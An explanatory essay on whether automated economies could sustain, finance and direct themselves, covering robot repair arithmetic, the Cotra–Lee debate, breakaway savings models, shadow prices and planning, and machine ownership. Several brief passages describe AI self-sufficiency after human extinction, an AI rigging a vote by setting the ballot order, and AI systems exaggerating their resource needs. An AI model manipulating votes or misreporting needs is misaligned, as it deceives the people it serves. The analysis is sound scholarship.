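Take a robot that fails every 500 hours and needs 20 robot-hours of repair. The cost is 20/500, or 4% of the fleet's time. A robot that fails every 50 hours and needs 60 robot-hours costs 60/50, or 120%. A hundred of these robots would work 5,000 hours between them before each had failed once, and would by then have created 6,000 hours of repairs. The fleet would fall further behind even if it did nothing else, and broken robots would pile up until none were left working. (These numbers are only illustrations, not measurements of actual robots.)

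The repair time has to include making the spare parts. Fitting a new elbow motor might take robots three hours, but the total could be many times higher if they also have to mine the copper, wind the coils and machine the shaft. A fleet that buys its motors from human suppliers may therefore look self-sustaining when it is not.

Robots would also have to look after power stations, mines and chip plants. Suppose this takes 50% of the reliable fleet's time, and its own repairs take 4%. If a robot lasts 25,000 hours and takes 5,000 robot-hours to build, including its share of new factories, replacing worn-out robots takes another 20%. That leaves 26% for growth and for whatever people want. A robot working 8,000 hours a year would have 2,080 hours to spare, enough to build another robot in about 2.4 years. If people used half the spare time for food and housing, it would take nearly five years.

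How long a machine runs before it fails also depends on its working conditions. The same robot might run for 500 hours in a clean warehouse and 50 in a flooded irrigation channel. A fleet with enough spares could survive a bad season, but it might not recover from a long one.

### Ten years or fifty

Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense is much harder than adequacy in one sector, because machines would have to manage without people in every sector that supports them at the same time. But in her January 2026 essay, Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. She wrote that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably continue to survive and grow for centuries.

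When Cotra and Lee debated the forecast, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of coming true within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never happen at 10% or 20%. They disagree less about software. Cotra recalled Lee saying he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Lee doubts there will be enough good robot bodies for it to use.

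Part of the dispute is about whether robots can match human hands. Lee points out that the human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that no sensors can yet record the signals guiding human hands, so robots lack the data to learn from. Others reply that self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and robots might likewise combine several kinds of sensor.

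Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better software could make existing robots useful without changing their hands. She wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the problem is unsolvable for now or just not yet profitable to solve. Lee accepts that hands might matter less if robots were cheap and reliable enough, because people could redesign the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

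Lee is more worried about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Even with a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots carried lunches around a university campus so well that he expected to see them everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere.

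Lee's standard is partly commercial. He says a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week would not be economically viable. But if each repair took 20 robot-hours, a fleet of these robots working continuously would spend about 12% of its time on repairs (20 of every 168 hours). The fleet could sustain itself even though no factory owner would buy the robots. Lee seems to allow for this, since he says an AI needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down weekly. Starship's slow growth is also imperfect evidence of what machines could do if they had to, because thin profit margins may explain some of it.

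Knowledge that nobody has written down is another obstacle. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

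The second reply matters more outside the chip plants. Collier observed that there may be little incentive to train AI specifically for the thousands of obscure inputs further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of these, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. If she is wrong and each job needs its own robot and training, Lee's timeline of decades looks more plausible.

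Distance adds to the problem. Lee mentions workers who climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect fibre-optic cables. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Workers at distant sites cannot easily cover for one another, so the total number of workers may stay high even when each site needs very few.

For this reason, the two also disagree about a weaker milestone, in which AI directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra suggests that a few thousand unskilled people might be enough, alongside millions of robots, but Lee says it would take far more people, probably tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to map the whole production chain and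 track how that number changes.

That count would probably settle more than further forecasts would. The farms and factories described earlier support Lee's view of the present, in which specialised machines do most of a job and people carry the parts and do the repairs, but they do not show how long this will last. Lee regards humanoid robots as the thing to watch, and says that a rapid rise in their numbers, even with mediocre hands, would be a sign that he was wrong.

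A much longer estimate deserves little weight because the difficulty ratings behind it came from language models. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, concludes that full self-sustainability could take more than a century at current levels of technology. The paper is still useful for its list of 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-diagnosis, spare parts and a sustainable energy supply.

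### If the robots worked, how fast could they multiply?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI could automate human labour. It describes three stages. First AI directs human workers, then robots replace them in fully autonomous factories, and eventually tiny machines build things at the atomic scale.

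In the first stage, which needs no new robots, AI would watch workers through phones or other sensors, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Forethought guesses that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. It adds a doubling of the manual workforce as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. Multiplied together, these make twelve, which the note rounds to a tenfold increase in physical output. The two productivity estimates are based on the gap between average and top performers, and it is doubtful that advice alone would close that gap. Some of the best firms are productive because they have better equipment or easier products to make.

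In the second stage, robots build more robots. Forethought estimates that their number could initially double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One of its methods compares the value of American factories and their equipment with what they add to output each year. They are worth roughly two years of that output, so factories that made only more factories could double in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less by assuming that superhuman AI would run the factories better.

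The other route is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because such growth would require new factories as well as new robots. It then shortens the estimate to about a year by assuming that AI replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of a robot's price.

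Both calculations assume that AI can already operate robots as well as people operate their own bodies, and the second also assumes that today's robots can do every physical job. Lee disputes this. A robot that earns $100,000 has earned the price of another robot at today's prices, but it has not replicated itself, because somebody still has to supply the chips. Mines and power stations probably need more capital for each dollar of output than factories do, so counting the whole supply chain would lengthen the first estimate too.

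Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper as more were built. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. It suggests days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that matter can organise itself that quickly, but a fruit fly grows on food that other organisms have made, while machines that sustained themselves would have to produce complex equipment such as lithography machines.

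*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates similar initial speeds and examines material limits more closely. Raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take around 20 billion tons of copper, but known and estimated undiscovered deposits total under 7 billion. The paper argues that better technology could extract copper from poorer rock or find substitutes. This is plausible, but it makes the growth depend on further inventions.

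The same paper gives the example of automated factories that can reproduce themselves in two years. If three-quarters of them make factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years. If only half make factories, doubling takes almost three and a half years. How fast the machines multiply therefore depends on how much of their output somebody is willing to reinvest.

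### Paying for the next machine

Part of the money for investment now comes from what workers save out of their wages. Automation could undermine this source by replacing the workers. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could pay for itself without those savings.

Their model has three inputs: physical capital K, human labour L and artificial labour Λ, meaning AI and robots that do tasks like workers but that people can buy, own and multiply like capital. The share of tasks already automated is β. In the main version of the model, output is

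Y = K^α M^(1−α), where M = [(1−β)a^θ L^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ).

M combines human and artificial labour, and a higher β gives more weight to machines. The term a^θ measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they still do, ρ determines how easily one kind of labour can substitute for the other, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

Each kind of income has its own saving rate. S is the savings out of capital and artificial-labour income, and R is the investment needed to continue the automation programme. R covers replacing worn-out equipment, maintaining the AI and automating further tasks at some minimum pace. The breakaway surplus is B = S − R. Breakaway occurs when B is at least zero, meaning that the owners' savings could cover all of R.

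Suppose that output is 100, of which 30 goes to capital, 30 to artificial labour and 40 to workers. Savings are 40% of the first two incomes and 10% of wages, and required investment is 26. Capital and artificial labour then provide 12 each, so investment would fall 2 short without the 4 that workers save. If 10 of income moves from workers to artificial labour, savings from capital and artificial labour rise to 28, which is enough to fund the investment without workers' savings.

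| Case | Capital income | Artificial-labour income | Wages | Non-labour saving | Workers' saving | Required investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 30 | 30 | 40 | 24 | 4 | 26 |
| 10 moves to artificial labour | 30 | 40 | 30 | 28 | 3 | 26 |
| The same, but output falls to 96 | 28.8 | 40 | 27.2 | 27.5 | 2.7 | 26 |

The first two rows hold output, the saving rates and required investment fixed, but automating more tasks would probably change all of them. For example, if required investment rose from 26 to 29, the programme would still need 1 from the workers even after the shift.

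The third row shows that automation can bring breakaway closer even while it lowers output, which may be the model's most surprising result. This could happen if companies gave tasks to machines that were not yet as productive as the people they replaced. Total income would fall, but a larger share would go to owners, who save more of what they receive. In the example, total income is 4 lower, yet automation is better able to fund itself. Breakaway is therefore a poor measure of whether automation is working well.

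Breakaway may also be temporary. Edhan and Hellman call it "viable" if the economy stays in it. When the surplus has shrunk to zero, the next step of automation must generate at least as much extra saving as it adds in costs. That can get harder as fewer tasks remain to be automated. In a simple version of the model, the same advance in automation costs twice as much when 10% of tasks remain as when 20% remain, although the advance required may get smaller.

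Adding artificial labour always increases non-labour saving, but it also adds upkeep. In the simple version, more artificial labour brings breakaway closer only if the extra saving covers the extra maintenance and any added cost of automating further tasks. This is like the repair arithmetic, with money in place of robot-hours. Robots that break down often could earn their owners a good income and still move the economy further from breakaway. More artificial labour can raise or lower wages, depending on how easily machines substitute for people.

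Edhan and Hellman also find that investors may start gradually reducing their use of workers' savings while those savings are still worth having. Suppose workers' savings bring in 4 a year and using them costs 3 in fees and other complications, so they are worth using today. If investors expect wages to collapse and the savings to soon bring in only 1, with costs still at 3, they can benefit from starting to switch early because changing the source of finance quickly is expensive. The result depends on outside finance costing more than the owners' own money.

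The model describes the conditions that would have to hold, but does not predict when they will. It also classifies savings by the type of income they come from, not by who saves. If a factory worker owns shares, her income from them is capital income, and whatever she saves from it counts as owners' savings. So an economy that no longer needed savings from wages could still have millions of workers among its investors, or almost none.

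### Self-financing without self-sufficiency, and the reverse

Edhan and Hellman distinguish a machine economy's ability to reproduce itself from its ability to finance itself. Their definition allows breakaway while people still do some of the tasks, as in the second row of the table, where workers earn 30 of every 100. Owners in that economy could pay for a new chip plant entirely out of profits, but the plant would stop if the technicians died, because money cannot buy a skill that no person or machine still has.

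Conversely, a fleet of robots able to maintain itself could still shrink if its owners had it make other things instead. Suppose that robots could mine, build and repair everything, and that all income, say 100 units, went to their owners. If the owners saved only 20 when upkeep and further automation required 26, there would be no wages from which to make up the difference. The owners would have to give up further automation, and if upkeep alone required more than 20, the fleet would begin to shrink.

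## How would people tell an automated economy what to make?

Machines that could repair themselves and pay for their own replacements would still need instructions on how much bread to make. Managers now make many of the decisions about how much to produce. A baker who sells out by ten in the morning orders more flour, and the miller then orders more wheat. Without human managers, some other process would have to turn people's wants into production targets, first for loaves and then for tractors, electricity and ball bearings, which few people want for their own sake.

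People could make their wants known by buying things, by voting or by telling a planner. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) explains that these methods differ in where the information ends up. In an election, a central commission collects and counts the preferences of scattered voters, and an auctioneer collects bids in much the same way. In an idealised free market, nobody collects all the information, and prices emerge from many separate trades. A society can mix the methods, for example by voting on a tax and leaving the rest to shoppers. But a vote for more vegetables does not specify how many pumps to build, so that number still has to be calculated.

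### Purchases as votes

The computer scientist David McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which people take no part in manufacturing or management. He compares its market to a democracy in which people vote for products by buying them. The machines would aim to maximise consumption weighted by market price, so a loaf that sells for 2 would count twice as much as an apple that sells for 1.

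His model has a list of goods, numbered i, and a list of production processes, numbered k. Process k runs at a rate z_k, using up some goods and producing others. Nature supplies an endowment of further goods, such as land. The amount of good i left over for people is

x_i = Endow_i + Σ_k z_k (Out_{k,i} − In_{k,i}),

where Out and In are the amounts that process k makes and uses when it runs at a rate of one. A plan is feasible if no x_i is negative, since the economy cannot use more of a good than it has.

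If x_i is zero, production uses up the whole supply and the good is "internal", like engines that go straight into cars. People buy the other goods, and each has a price p_i at which they buy exactly what is on offer. Internal goods have no market price, so McAllester sets theirs at zero.

A plan passes his test of optimality if no small feasible change would increase the value, at current prices, of what people receive. In symbols, Σ_i p_i dx_i ≤ 0 for every feasible set of small changes dx_i.

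Because McAllester's test holds prices fixed, it does not reward a machine for raising prices by producing less. Suppose 50 loaves sell for 2 each, but if only 40 were on sale, hungry people would use their savings to pay 3 each. The value of sales would rise from 100 to 120, so a machine with the simpler instruction to maximise that value would bake less bread. McAllester's test counts the ten missing loaves as a loss of 20 and ignores the rise in price.

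### From the price of bread to the price of energy

Shop prices do not determine how much energy a tractor should use. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed in 1939 that an optimal plan implies a value for each internal good, now called its shadow price. In McAllester's version of the result, a feasible plan is optimal exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

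Suppose an economy has 100 units of energy. One unit makes a tractor-hour. A tractor-hour plus another unit of energy makes a loaf, which sells for 2. A game takes four units of energy to make, and buyers offer 3 for it.

If the tractor breaks even, a tractor-hour must have the same shadow price as the unit of energy it uses. If the bakery breaks even, a tractor-hour and a unit of energy must together be worth 2, so each is worth 1. Tracing the energy gives the same answer. A loaf takes two units in total, so one more unit would yield half a loaf, worth 1.

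| Process | Inputs | Cost of inputs | Value of output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor-hour | 1 energy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loaf | 1 tractor-hour, 1 energy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Game, if buyers offer 3 | 4 energy | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Game, if buyers offer 4 | 4 energy | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A central planner would compare whole plans. If all the energy could make either 50 loaves worth 100 or 25 games worth 75, the planner would choose bread. A local producer would reach the same result without knowing anything about the other plans, making no games because each one costs 4 to make and sells for 3.

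This works because a shadow price measures what an input could contribute elsewhere. If a process in use made a profit at these prices, the planner could improve the plan by running it faster, because the extra inputs would create more value there than in their other uses. If it made a loss, running it more slowly would improve the plan.

Kantorovich saw this as a way to run a planned economy. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), he said that nobody could centralise a large economy "up to the last nail". He argued that local managers had to make some decisions, and that the right prices would make the decisions that were profitable for the system profitable for them too.

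McAllester concludes that central optimisation of this kind is essentially equivalent to a free market of profit-seeking agents. The equivalence applies to the solution, but the theorem does not show how either system would find it. He expects an automated economy to move towards the solution in small steps, remeasuring prices as it goes. He also warns that his test covers only small changes, so a plan could pass it and still be far from the best one.

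The test can also miss demand for new products. Before a game goes on sale, it counts as an internal good with a price of zero, so a plan that makes only bread passes the test even if people would gladly pay 10 for a game. An entrepreneur might risk making a few to find out. An automated economy would need some equivalent, such as trial batches that look like a waste of energy at current prices.

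### Richer buyers, less bread

Since every process breaks even, the entire income of 100 in this example goes to whoever owns the energy, unless the law shares it out. Suppose the income is shared widely at first, and people spend it all on 50 loaves. Then 40 of it moves from poorer households to richer ones. The richer households already have enough bread, so they bid up the price of a game to 4.

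Games now break even. A unit of energy creates the same value whether it goes to bread or games, so the quantities depend on what people can pay for. The poorer households buy 20 fewer loaves, which frees 40 units of energy, and the machines use them to make ten games. The new plan of 30 loaves and ten games passes McAllester's test. Price-weighted consumption is still 100, because the loaves are worth 60 and the games are worth 40. People need as much bread as before but eat 20 fewer loaves, and this does not lower the objective.

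McAllester acknowledges that rich people have more purchasing power although the needs of the poor are more pressing, and that people in poor health have needs that others do not. He suggests that prices would better reflect human values if everyone had the same basic income, and then sets fairness aside for the rest of the paper.

Equal incomes would prevent the shift from bread to games in this example, but they would not make purchases an accurate measure of need. If everyone received 10 and one person had to spend 4 on insulin, that person would have only 6 left for everything else, and so less influence over what else was made than someone who didn't need insulin.

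### What the price leaves out

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. Its builder can estimate the money lost from fewer tourists but can't put a price on the lost beauty. Mises did not think this was a serious defect of calculating in money, because people can weigh beauty directly when they decide whether to build. In a fully automated economy, machines would make that decision unless somebody had arranged for a person to make it, and they would take into account only what their objective included.

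Pollution is easier to deal with in principle. If making each game did 1 unit's worth of harm to the neighbours, its full cost would be 5, not 4. A tax of 1 per game would stop production unless buyers were willing to pay 5. But somebody would first have to estimate the harm, and the estimate could not come from the price of games.

McAllester describes his test as a static condition, and people who are not yet born cannot buy anything. If the 100 units of energy came from a store that never refilled, a plan that used up the whole store this year would still pass the test. A new factory that starts producing next year would add nothing to this year's consumption.

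The Polish economist Oskar Lange, writing in 1967, argued that current prices are a poor guide to long-term investment because investment changes incomes, technology and even wants. People did not demand television sets, for example, until there was a television industry. He proposed choosing a long-term objective, such as the growth of national income over a set period, and calculating future shadow prices from it. But whether that period should be ten years or a hundred can't be worked out from prices.

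The television industry at least offered people something new. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it had helped create. McAllester's test would not reward advertising directly, since an advertisement uses energy and adds nothing to what people consume. But once advertising had changed people's tastes, the machines would measure the new prices and adjust production to them. A company that could raise its own prices would also have a motive to advertise, unlike a planner following the test.

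The objective works better for goods that only machines use. If robots used a unit of energy to build a spare robot that no process needed, the robot would add no value, so an optimal plan would not include it. Machines would make chips and bearings only to the extent that these helped produce something people bought. This holds only if people's purchases alone set the prices. If AI systems had bank accounts and bought chips for their own purposes, those chips would have a market price, and the economy would partly serve the machines. Competition could also shift companies' goals away from what people want.

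### When an AI does the shopping

A standard economic argument for letting purchases decide is based on the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. According to the theorem, if there is a market for everything people care about and nobody can influence prices, trade leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. This is a weak standard. Thirty loaves and ten games can meet it, since the richer households would lose their games if production went back to 50 loaves.

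The theorem also assumes that whoever makes a choice is the one who benefits from it. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) asks what happens when AI systems choose on people's behalf, shape what those people want, or have welfare of their own. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

Perrier divides AI systems into tools, delegates that choose for somebody else, self-directed agents, and beings whose welfare matters because, for example, they are conscious. When comparing outcomes, Perrier counts only the welfare of people, self-directed agents and beings of the last kind. Perrier does not claim that any existing AI's welfare counts, and notes that a system can be a powerful strategist without its welfare counting.

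Perrier proves that the market outcome is still efficient under seven conditions:

- Society settles whose welfare counts before trading begins.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- A delegate has the same objective as the person it serves, or a charge corrects for the difference.
- Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or being subject to regulation.
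- Prices reflect where a product came from, its quality and who is liable for it.
- No one can influence prices, and everyone whose welfare counts gets the best bundle they can afford.
- Some slightly different bundle would always make each of them a little better off.

The proof is the standard one. Suppose another feasible outcome were better for somebody and worse for nobody. It would have to cost more at current prices, or people would already have chosen it. But the economy produces the most valuable output it can at those prices, so no such outcome exists.

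The third condition can fail when an AI shops for someone. Suppose a woman would value a basket of bread at 10 and a basket of games at 8.5. Her AI has learned her tastes from patchy feedback and scores the bread at 9 and the games at 9.5, so it buys the games and leaves her 1.5 worse off. Perrier shows that, if both sets of scores use the same scale, the loss cannot exceed twice the AI's largest error. The largest error here is 1, so she could lose at most 2. Shops would still sell everything they stocked, and the sales figures would not reveal the mistake.

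If one of the theorem's conditions fails, the outcome is no longer guaranteed to be efficient, but it may still be. Perrier accepts that delegation, manipulation and hidden quality are familiar market failures, but argues that AI could make them much more common because delegates would be cheap and companies could deliberately engineer people's preferences. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how companies will use AI and does not follow from the theorem.

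### Enough instead of as much as possible

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) would replace economic growth as the objective. They belong to the post-growth school, which rejects growth as a goal for wealthy countries. They argue that markets respond to people's ability to pay and to wants influenced by advertising, so training AI to serve endless growth would be dangerous.

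They propose "satisficing", or meeting several separate thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. More of one good cannot make up for a shortage of another. They take the thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring marks the least people need and whose outer ring marks the most the planet can bear. Caps on energy and materials would stop efficiency gains from raising total use.

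In the bread economy, this could mean making at least 35 loaves and using at most 90 units of energy. The bread would take 70 units and leave 20, enough for five games. Since the poorer households can afford only 30 loaves at the old price, someone would have to subsidise the other five or give them away.

Kantorovich's mathematics can accommodate this, because a planner can add floors and caps as extra constraints and calculate shadow prices as before. The post-growth proposal therefore departs less from optimisation than it first appears to. Once the thresholds are met, the planner still needs a way to decide whether to use the last 20 units for five games or ten more loaves. If the cap were 60 units, 35 loaves would be impossible, so the planner would also need a rule for which threshold to break.

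Ruan instead proposes valuing each activity by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, with prices as only one signal. The theory covers health, agency, distribution and ecological limits, and gains in one area cannot make up for a critical shortfall in another. Ruan deliberately uses no equations and leaves measurement for later. The theory might help people judge a production plan, but a machine could not yet use it to calculate one.

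### What faster computers can settle

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI might remove the computational obstacle to replacing markets, and that advanced AI might understand human needs better than today's institutions do. This reopens the socialist calculation debate, which began with Mises in 1920.

Mises accepted that people under socialism could trade consumer goods. A beer drinker could swap his lemonade coupons for a teetotaller's beer coupons, and the authorities could learn from the exchange rate between cigars and cigarettes. But the state would own all the mines and machines and never trade them, so mines and machines would have no prices. Mises argued that without these prices, planners could not work out whether to use a river for electricity or extend a coal mine.

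Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the prices by trial and error. They would announce a price, raise it if demand exceeded supply and lower it if there was a surplus. If they priced energy at 0.8 in the bread economy, a loaf would cost 1.6 to make and sell for 2, so bakeries would ask for more energy than was available. At 1.2, a loaf would cost 2.4 to make, and bakeries would stop buying energy. The price would settle at 1.

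By 1967 Lange thought that even this was unnecessary. He wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market looked like a computing device of "the preelectronic age". He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, but that limit matters much less now. With Kantorovich's shadow prices, planners who have the right data can also work out what a river's water is worth to the plan without anyone trading the river, which answers Mises on his own example.

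Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, doubted that central planners could have the right data. If planners knew all the facts, he wrote, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But much useful knowledge is scattered and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are sailing half empty. Statistics leave out this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

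Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce and its users economise even if they have no idea why. Suppose a storm halved the bread economy's energy and the price of a loaf rose to 3. The shadow price of energy would rise to 1.5 and the cost of a game to 6. A game maker would need to know only the new price of energy and could respond without hearing about the storm.

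*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is sympathetic to planning, says even opponents now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. But it considers Hayek's objection still valid, because an optimal planner would not know what to compute.

AI may weaken that objection too. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can store and analyse. They cite the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, which used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

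In their model, local managers should own the equipment if nobody else can acquire their knowledge, because ownership gives them a reason to learn more. Once others can acquire that knowledge, central ownership is better if the gains from coordination are large enough. Suppose a café manager's extra effort is worth half as much when she works alone as when she works with headquarters. In the version with two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if coordination multiplies the value of her effort by more than 2.5. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

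The economist Daron Acemoglu is more doubtful. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, he takes Hayek's point about statistics to mean that even an all-powerful language model could not cope with dispersed knowledge. Full automation would undermine part of this argument, because knowledge about production would no longer be in people's heads. If driverless lorries carried all the freight, their computers would record which ones were half empty.

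People's preferences would still be in their heads. Hayek wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", and Kantorovich admitted that his models described industry better than consumer demand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think machines may always have difficulty learning preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones. Keeping shops therefore seems sensible, even if a computer sets every other price. McAllester's scheme does this, and neither Mises nor Lange proposed to abolish trade in consumer goods.

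A recent simulation appears to support going further. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with a simulated market in economies of 150 sectors. The score combined unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, so lower was better. Across the ten main trials, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31.

The comparison heavily favored the planner, as Fernández Salguero explains. Unlike the firms, the planner had direct access to the table showing what each sector needs from the others. The model also assumed that the planner never violated rights. The market had only 140 firms, so at least ten sectors had no producer, and in a typical run about 41% of sectors had none. The results show that the software works, but they are not evidence that planning would outperform real markets.

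More computing power does not ensure honest reporting either. Kantorovich said planning depends on giving people a personal interest in supplying complete and correct information. If separate AI systems ran the bakery and the games factory, and each was told to maximise its own output, either could gain by exaggerating its energy needs.

### Disagreement about the goal

Even a planner with perfect information would need a goal. Kantorovich thought planners could compromise between several criteria, or optimise industry and leave consumption to experts. After listing such options, he said that "too many 'can' mean that the problem is very far from solution".

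O'Neill and colleagues would have AI prepare a range of sustainable options, then have people discuss them and choose by direct democracy. This would give a poor household the same say as a rich one and let people protect things that aren't for sale, such as a waterfall. But a simple vote does not record how strongly people feel, and a majority might vote down something that a few people badly need. Voting seems better suited to setting floors, caps, taxes and basic incomes than to deciding how many games to make.

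Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century. Suppose three residents of an automated farming district must choose one crop. Ana prefers wheat, then vegetables, then cotton. Ben prefers vegetables, then cotton, then wheat. Chloe prefers cotton, then wheat, then vegetables. Wheat beats vegetables, vegetables beat cotton, and cotton beats wheat, each by two votes to one. If the residents vote on two crops and then put the winner against the third, the crop left until last always wins. An AI that drew up the ballot could therefore choose the crop by setting the order of the votes.

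## Who would own and command the machines?

Ana, Ben and Chloe can choose the district's crop only if whoever runs the machines has to respect their vote. If a company in another country owns the tractors, it may plant cotton even if the residents vote for vegetables. Even the company might not fully control the tractors. Legal title gives its holder the right to use, lease or sell a machine, whereas technical command is the ability to start it, stop it or change what it does. The owner of an old tractor has both, but the manufacturer of a driverless tractor may be able to control it in ways its owner cannot.

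### The farmer's tractor and the maker's software

People can own a machine without fully controlling it, as John Deere's farm machinery shows. RFD-TV's *Deere & Co. Reaches $99 Million “Right to Repair” Settlement* describes farmers who own their tractors but not the software needed to run them. When a part fails, the machine's electronics record a fault code, and a replacement may not work until somebody uses software to pair it with the machine. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, Deere makes the only tools that can do every electronic repair on its equipment, and it gave them only to authorised dealers. A farmer whose combine broke down during harvest might have had to wait for a dealer and pay whatever the dealer charged.

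The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025, and three more states joined the next month, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*. Deere called the suit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repair services it did not directly provide, Raza (2026) reported in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*.

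The two sides announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Deere must for ten years offer owners and independent repair shops the same repair tools as its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms". The tools include software to reset electronic locks and reprogram the small computers that control the engine and other parts. Most must be available as soon as the order takes effect, but Deere has until 31 December 2026 to provide some, including the ability to reprogram a machine offline. Deere must also offer any new repair tool once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. Ferguson (2026) explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the terms must take account of what farmers can afford, so that Deere cannot get round the order by charging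 too much.

The order becomes legally binding only when Judge Iain Johnston signs it, and the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Company* page lists the case as pending. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime, without admitting that it broke the law. Farmers also brought a class action, which Deere agreed to settle for $99 million. Johnston has given the settlement preliminary approval and will hold a hearing on its fairness on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports a payment of roughly $395 per farmer after legal fees.

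The FTC settlement gives farmers much more power to repair their machines but little more power to change them. Deere keeps its intellectual property and can provide the tools by subscription. The order treats a machine as fully repaired when it works to factory specifications, so farmers gain no right to replace Deere's design. For some engines, Deere first needs the consent of the unnamed company that supplies them, which a farmer may never have dealt with.

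Driverless machines would make this matter more. On the modelled Indiana farm, the subscription for driving software cost about four times as much per hectare as the wages it saved. An order about repairs would probably not help a farmer who could fix the tractor but no longer afford the software that steers it.

### Five possible owners

An automated economy could combine several kinds of owner and commander. The table shows roughly how each would work if today's legal rules carried over.

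| Who is in charge | What gives them command | Who could remove them | What they owe people who own nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private shareholders | Title to the machines, with votes in proportion to shares | Other shareholders, a buyer, creditors or a court | Taxes, and whatever else the law requires |
| A government | Law, police and sometimes title | Voters, or rivals within the state | Whatever citizens can claim by law, and usually little to foreigners |
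| The firm that supplies the AI | Updates, servers and access keys | Regulators, or customers able to switch | Little beyond taxes, unless they are customers |
| The public, through shared ownership | Title held equally or by a common fund | Members voting together, or a legislature | An equal share, provided they count as members |
| Machines with legal personality | A right to own property and sign contracts | The legislature or court that granted the right | Whatever the law attached to that right |

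Shareholders can sack a director who loses them money. Someone with no shares, job or money to spend has no such influence over the company and would have to go through the government. Where elections are free, governments answer to people without property too, but citizens of a country with few machines could not vote in the country that had them.

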